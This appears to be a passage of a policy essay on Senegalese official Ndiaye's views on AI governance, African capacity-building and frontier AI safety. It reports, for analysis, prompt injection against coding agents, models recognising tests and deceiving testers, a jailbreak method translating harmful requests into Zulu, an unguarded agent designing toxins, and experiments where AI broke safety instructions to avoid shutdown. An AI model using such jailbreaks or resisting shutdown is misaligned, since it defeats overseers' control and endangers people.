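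Ndiaye does not seem to want such a delay. According to Africa Soft Power, he called in 2025 for governance that all regions design together, and added that for Africa "the time to shape that future is now". The two statements are compatible if African countries take part now and build capacity as they go. The South Centre asked for roughly this in Geneva when it called for an equal voice in shaping the rules, along with the money and training to use it effectively. Ndiaye would make his own case better this way, because a government that wanted to keep others waiting could quote his "only" against him.

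The three abilities he groups together should also be considered separately. To negotiate well, a country needs to understand AI and know how to govern it, but it does not need to build advanced models. The advisory body accepted that not every society needs large numbers of computer scientists to develop its own models. The UN scientific panel took a similar view in a November 2026 brief, described in UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel found several ways to build capacity and recommended no single one. It said that expertise, good institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems matter as well as chips and models, and that countries can work with native speakers to test how well systems perform in local languages. A small Senegalese team could test chatbots in Wolof for far less than a data centre costs, and could bring evidence to Geneva that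 few other delegations had.

Countries can also influence the agenda before they have much AI of their own. Barbados, which has no frontier developer, hosted a special summit on AI safety with the UN on 23 November 2026. Participants proposed regional pools of shared AI chips to give every country access to basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing document urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The document is not binding, but it put Ndiaye's main concern at the centre of a meeting about safety.

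### Does being present bring influence?

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) surveyed who takes part in international AI agreements. Their "Global Majority" is roughly the Global South. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international agreement on AI, but none had signed it by July 2025. The advisory body counted countries by membership of the drafting group, so its count would include these five even though they had not signed the treaty.

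This could mean that the five had little influence and did not like the result, or that they got much of what they wanted but were slow to sign for domestic reasons. Okolo and Raji record who attended and who signed, but to know which explanation is right, someone would have to compare successive drafts of the convention with what each delegation had asked for. Their evidence does show that a place in the negotiations is a risky measure of power, which is also Ndiaye's point.

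While Ndiaye stresses what a delegation knows, Okolo and Raji propose involving it earlier. They want countries of the Global South to help originate agreements, not merely attend "on the sidelines" or sign texts that others have finished. Even a well-trained delegation would have almost no influence on a text it first saw on the day of the signing.

### The case for smaller groups

There is a reasonable case for leaving some of this work to a few countries. A government with a leading AI developer on its territory can inspect the company, fine it or block a release, which Senegal's government cannot do. Fewer countries can also agree faster, which matters when companies release new models every few months. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* makes the related argument that it is too early to centralise AI governance and that many separate efforts better suit such a new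 and complex problem. That argument is stronger against a powerful world agency than against the advisory body's proposals for a loose network connected by a small UN office.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a recent example of action by a small group. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, according to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the companies also promised outside testing and ways to shut systems down, but that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak.

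No African government signed the Paris Call, and neither did the United States, China, Google or Meta. Of the six governments that signed, only France and Canada are home to any of the ten companies. The group is small enough to act quickly, but it lacks the power such a group is supposed to have, because the governments best placed to enforce the Call's promises did not sign.

The usual reply to the case for small groups is that the effects of AI reach beyond them. The Paris signatories themselves called the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global". The advisory body argued that rules have to cover the whole world to deal with cross-border incidents and to prevent a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by weakening their standards. Other countries can still sign the Paris Call, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka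 güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). But if Senegal did so, it would be signing a text that others had written, which is what Okolo and Raji warn against.

This reply is convincing for rules about how companies treat people and their data around the world, but less so for testing a dangerous model before release. Few people have the access and skill to do that, and 193 governments could take years to agree on a method. Small groups could reasonably do the testing if they published what they safely could and gave other countries a say in what to test for. Input from other countries would help because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in a language the testers had not tried.

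### His praise for China

Ndiaye has been much warmer about China than about the multinationals he accuses of colonising Africa. In Shanghai in July 2026, he told the state-run news site China.org.cn that cooperation with China was a great opportunity for the Global South, especially Africa. He said the Global South greatly appreciated China's openness, which he described as a value it shares with the UN. He also spoke well of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and which launched that month with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills. His wording is unclear, but he seems to have meant that the organization could help with the aims of the Geneva dialogue, such as tackling risks and helping every country benefit from AI.

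The remarks appear in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China’s Open Approach Creates New Opportunities for AI Development* (2026). The same Fudan centre published his answer about capacity, co-hosted the forum at which he was speaking, and is a founding member of the capacity network, which it helped to coordinate. It compiled the text from China.org.cn's coverage, and the two short paragraphs contain no criticism. They are good evidence that Ndiaye welcomes Chinese help, but weaker evidence of what he thinks of China's part in AI governance as a whole, since guests at a forum do not usually criticise their hosts.

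His praise for China is partly consistent with his warning about imposed solutions. He objects to outsiders who leave no room for local companies, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek release open-weight models that African developers can adapt. By February 2026, China had also put forward an institution for the capacity network, while no G7 country had. That gives someone trying to make the network work a practical reason to be grateful.

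But a Chinese data centre in Africa can create the same dependence as an American one. China's new organisation also raises the same question as the Paris Call about whether African governments helped write the founding text or only signed it. Ndiaye does not address this in the published remarks. If China drafted the text and the others accepted it, they did so freely, but that would not be the co-design he asks for.

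## How does his position relate to the AI safety agenda of richer countries?

When Ndiaye talks about safety, he mostly means whether Africans can trust the AI products they use. In May 2025 he told Socialnetlink that Africa needs a continental framework to confirm that any AI developed or deployed there has gone through every stage of validation, using current international standards. Richer countries that lead on AI safety focus on the most capable models and what they could do anywhere in the world, such as deceive people, help with a cyberattack or escape human control.

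### Validating AI before people use it

Ndiaye wants the framework very quickly, partly because African organisations were already announcing AI "made in Africa" and partly because AI agents were arriving. Agents plan and carry out tasks on their own, for instance by browsing the web or running software, and Ndiaye said this autonomy makes validation more urgent. He also has a commercial reason, since he fears that without recognised standards the continent could end up with AI that only Africans can use.

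Moving so fast is hard to combine with his advice not to copy strict foreign rules too early. A government could try to do both by starting with a short law that requires tests for a few risky uses, such as medical advice, and leaving the rest until it knows more. Ndiaye did not say which products he would cover, who would test them or who would pay. Payment matters because a fee that is trivial for a multinational could put a small Senegalese company out of business. *Technologies, intelligence artificielle, mondialisation et éducation en Afrique de l’Ouest* (2025), the think tank WATHI's summary of a talk he gave in October 2024, recommends rules that are clear, inclusive and able to evolve, which would suit a gradual approach.

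The harm from copying would depend on the rule. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training a small model with 8 billion parameters can take about 14 times fewer operations, and adapting one about 200,000 times fewer. An African version of this rule would affect almost no African companies. But the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, apply to small systems too, and a start-up in Dakar might struggle with the paperwork. Ndiaye's warning makes much more sense for rules like these.

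Agents also make validation harder. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. An agent that passes every laboratory test could still encounter such instructions later. Some models may also recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to what they do afterwards. Ndiaye's framework would therefore have to include continued checks on agents in use. He would probably agree, since he told Socialnetlink that attention to ethics should run from design through deployment to monitoring.

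### The fear of secret trials

Ndiaye warns that others could use Africans to test treatments that combine AI with biotechnology or nanotechnology. He told UN News in January 2024 that regulation had not dealt with some aspects of this and that existing rules were not enforced effectively, so "it could happen without anyone knowing". In May 2025 he presented such trials as one way the global race to master AI could harm Africa.

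He gave no example in either interview. The nearest well-documented cases are a drug trial that didn't use AI and an AI-related project that didn't involve medical treatment. In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic in Kano, Nigeria, Pfizer gave an experimental antibiotic, Trovan, to about 100 children and an established drug to about 100 others. Eleven of the children died, five of them after taking Trovan, and families later said nobody had told them about the experiment. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said meningitis had caused the deaths. The trial became widely known only in December 2000, when Joe Stephens reported on it in the *Washington Post*. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to a $75 million settlement with the state of Kano.

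The other case is Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It gave hundreds of thousands of Kenyans cryptocurrency in return for scans of their irises, to build a way of telling humans from AI online. Kenya suspended the scans in August 2023, and in May 2025 its High Court ordered the project to delete the data because the collection had been unlawful.

Kano is the better precedent for Ndiaye's fear, because a foreign company ran a medical trial on vulnerable people there and most of the world didn't hear about it for four years. In Kenya, crowds queued in public and the authorities intervened. Both cases make it reasonable to worry about weak oversight, but neither is evidence that anyone has secretly tested an AI-based treatment on Africans. A trial of implanted devices would be hard to hide, because it would need surgeons, imported equipment and follow-up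 visits. Ethics committees and drug regulators with enough staff to inspect trials would probably reduce this danger more than a new AI law would, which fits Ndiaye's complaint about enforcement.

### Who makes the case on frontier models?

Ndiaye does not appear to have taken a public position on the particular dangers of frontier models, on humans losing control of AI, or on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. He may have discussed these topics in an interview about trustworthy AI, but *Technologie*, a page from the Moroccan strategic studies institute IRES, lists only the interview's title. In his July 2026 remarks in Shanghai, published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, he mentions risks without specifying any.

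The case for including Africa in frontier safety therefore comes from other people. Many of them work at or with two organisations, the Global Center on AI Governance and Research ICT Africa. Several have also written or spoken together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view independently.

### A model that passes its tests

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risk from deployment risk. Model risk is harm from what a model can do, such as help with a biological attack. Deployment risk comes from how and where people use it. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and helps to develop Kenya's AI policy, accepts that model risks deserve serious attention. But she argues that international work increasingly measures them and overlooks more ordinary harms, such as credit scoring that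 shuts informal workers out of finance or an automated welfare system that allows no appeal.

Suppose a company tests whether a new model can help with biological weapons, is skilled at hacking or tends to deceive its testers. The model passes, but nobody tries it in Pulaar. A clinic in northern Senegal then uses it to translate a nurse's French instructions into Pulaar, and it translates the word for an antibiotic as the word for an insecticide. Orembo says machines have made this kind of error and credits the example to the UN's scientific panel.

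If the model got one instruction in 200 dangerously wrong, a clinic that translated 40 a day would give out a dangerous instruction about every five days. A suitable test would be inexpensive. A Pulaar speaker with medical training who checked 600 typical translations would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such error, because the chance that all 600 would be free of them is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

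Finding an error is useful only if someone has to act on it. Orembo argues that safety proposals often assume working courts, strong data-protection authorities and a press that can expose failures. These institutions can pressure a company to respond to a bad test result, but where they are weak, publishing the result may change nothing.

Orembo's distinction is useful but not sharp. A model's proficiency in Pulaar is as much a property of the model as its knowledge of viruses, and developers could test both before release. This supports her wider argument, because it means somebody has chosen which abilities count as a safety matter.

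She reports that participants in the safety session at the Geneva dialogue disagreed about what mattered. Scientists warned that frontier models had shown the ability to deceive humans, while a middle bloc wanted compatible national systems built on common standards. Most governments from the Global South focused on power and capacity. South Africa's speaker called for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries, and a delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards. Pakistan's objection is a problem for Ndiaye's validation framework, which would rely on international standards. If a standard required tests only in English and French, the model in the clinic could meet it without being tested in any other language.

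### What the UN's scientists found

Eight of the scientific panel's 40 members come from African countries, including Adji Bousso Dieng from Senegal. The panel found that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to resist attacks and limit the damage. Safeguards may also fit local habits badly. For example, a filter designed around English emails and bank cards could miss an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. The panel also reports an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South into sexualised deepfakes.

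The panel's most important finding for the argument about inclusion is that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach demonstrated this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They translated harmful English requests with an ordinary translation service and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It complied with about half of the requests in Zulu, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in English. Developers have had three years to improve their models, so the exact figures are out of date. But the method requires no knowledge of Zulu, so a criminal in London could use it as easily as one in Durban. Richer countries therefore have a selfish reason to want African languages in their safety tests.

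The same panel takes the dangers of frontier models seriously. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and it points to laboratory experiments in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown. It also found that most advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, so safety depends largely on the companies' goodwill. Richer countries are better placed than Senegal to check a frontier model, but they don't control the process either.

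### An African safety agenda

Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) set out the fullest African plan in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They argue that frontier models pose risks to everyone but affect people unequally, and they consider these risks alongside election deepfakes, fraud, job losses and environmental damage from AI. In an index that one of their organisations compiled, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Kenya was the only one with evidence of government frameworks, government actions and work outside government. The data end in November 2023, before the African Union adopted its AI strategy, so the picture may have improved.

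They propose five steps:

- Base AI policy on human rights, with particular protection for the people most exposed to social and economic harm.
- Set up an African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models, study risks on the continent and obtain enough compute to evaluate frontier models.
- Teach the public about AI and its risks, through free online courses, school lessons and campaigns.
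- Build early-warning systems for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, and create tests in more than 25 African languages.
- Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years, which would also bargain collectively with technology companies.

The proposed institute could do the testing for Ndiaye's validation framework, beginning with the cheaper tests. Checking medical translations in 25 languages, at 600 sentences each, would require 15,000 sentences, people to judge them and ordinary paid access to the models, but companies would not have to reveal any secrets. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release is much harder, because the institute would need the developer's permission and far more computing power.

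Kenya was the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes when Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had joined without a safety institute of its own. It was also the only African member Orembo named in July 2026. She argued that a regional institute working through the African Union would be more realistic than one in each of 54 countries.

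In its submission to the UN dialogue, the African Observatory on Responsible AI broadens the meaning of safety to include making society more resilient as well as making AI systems safer. It wants governments, for instance, to prepare traditional crisis services for harm that AI makes easier to cause. It also wants procedures for withdrawing AI tools that fail to respect people's rights. This broader approach is sensible where a government has little influence over developers but runs hospitals and emergency services.

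Not all African researchers put ordinary harms first. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a September 2025 webinar at which Darlington Akogo of the Ghanaian company minoHealth AI presented his work on an AI agent called Moremi Bio. He had prompted it, without safety guardrails, to design toxic substances, and he concluded that such tools could help people with little technical expertise to cause serious harm. A design is still far from a working weapon, since somebody has to make the substance and get it to work. But Akogo wants governments to act before anyone does so, and his reasoning is very similar to that behind frontier testing in London or Washington.

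### Why frontier testing matters to Africa

A dangerous model can harm countries that never deployed it. Senegal could ban a model from every clinic and still suffer if someone abroad used it to design a virus or attack the software behind mobile payments. The damage might well be worse in Senegal than in the country where the attack began, since the panel found that the Global South has limited ability to cope. Careful deployment in Africa would not protect against this, so African governments depend on somebody testing the model before its release.

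That testing has to involve a few companies. Institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the panel counts for 2025, and private firms made 91 per cent of all such models. Safety institutes in richer countries have agreements that let them examine some frontier models before release. It is reasonable for them to use that access to check for dangers that nobody else can, because a model cannot be recalled once its weights are public. Language tests can wait until a model is on sale, though with some risk to its first users.

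Orembo stresses, however, that this access is voluntary. A company could withdraw it, and Kenya's membership of the network does not oblige any developer to show Kenya a model. How much effort each kind of risk deserves also depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree enormously about that. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely will want far more of the money to go to clinics and credit scoring.

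### Where his argument leads

The frontier safety agenda starts from a premise close to Ndiaye's, that AI crosses borders and so some rules must too. Ndiaye applies this premise to exploited data workers and secret medical trials, harms that people would have to bring to Africa. It applies even better to an engineered disease or a cyberattack, which can reach Africa without anyone targeting the continent. By his reasoning, African governments should want a say in how others test frontier models, even if no African company ever builds one.

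Ndiaye's priorities still differ from those of richer countries, because he puts building capacity first, even when he talks about international dialogue. This is defensible where there are so few AI specialists. If a Senegalese researcher does not test a model on weapons, a better-equipped team in London may do it anyway, but probably nobody else will test it in Pulaar.

The two agendas could seriously conflict over open-weight models. Ndiaye wants Africans to adapt these models, and the panel agrees that they have advantages for sovereignty. But it also found that users can remove the safeguards and that developers cannot monitor or stop misuse. If richer governments responded by restricting the release of open-weight models, African companies could lose their most practical way to reduce dependence.

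Governments could restrict only the models that tests show to have dangerous abilities. This would do little harm to African developers, because a small model is often enough to translate clinic instructions or recognise a crop disease. A restriction based on size alone might cover many of the models they need. Safety institutes are likely to influence which rule governments choose, and Kenya is the only African country known to belong to the institutes' network.
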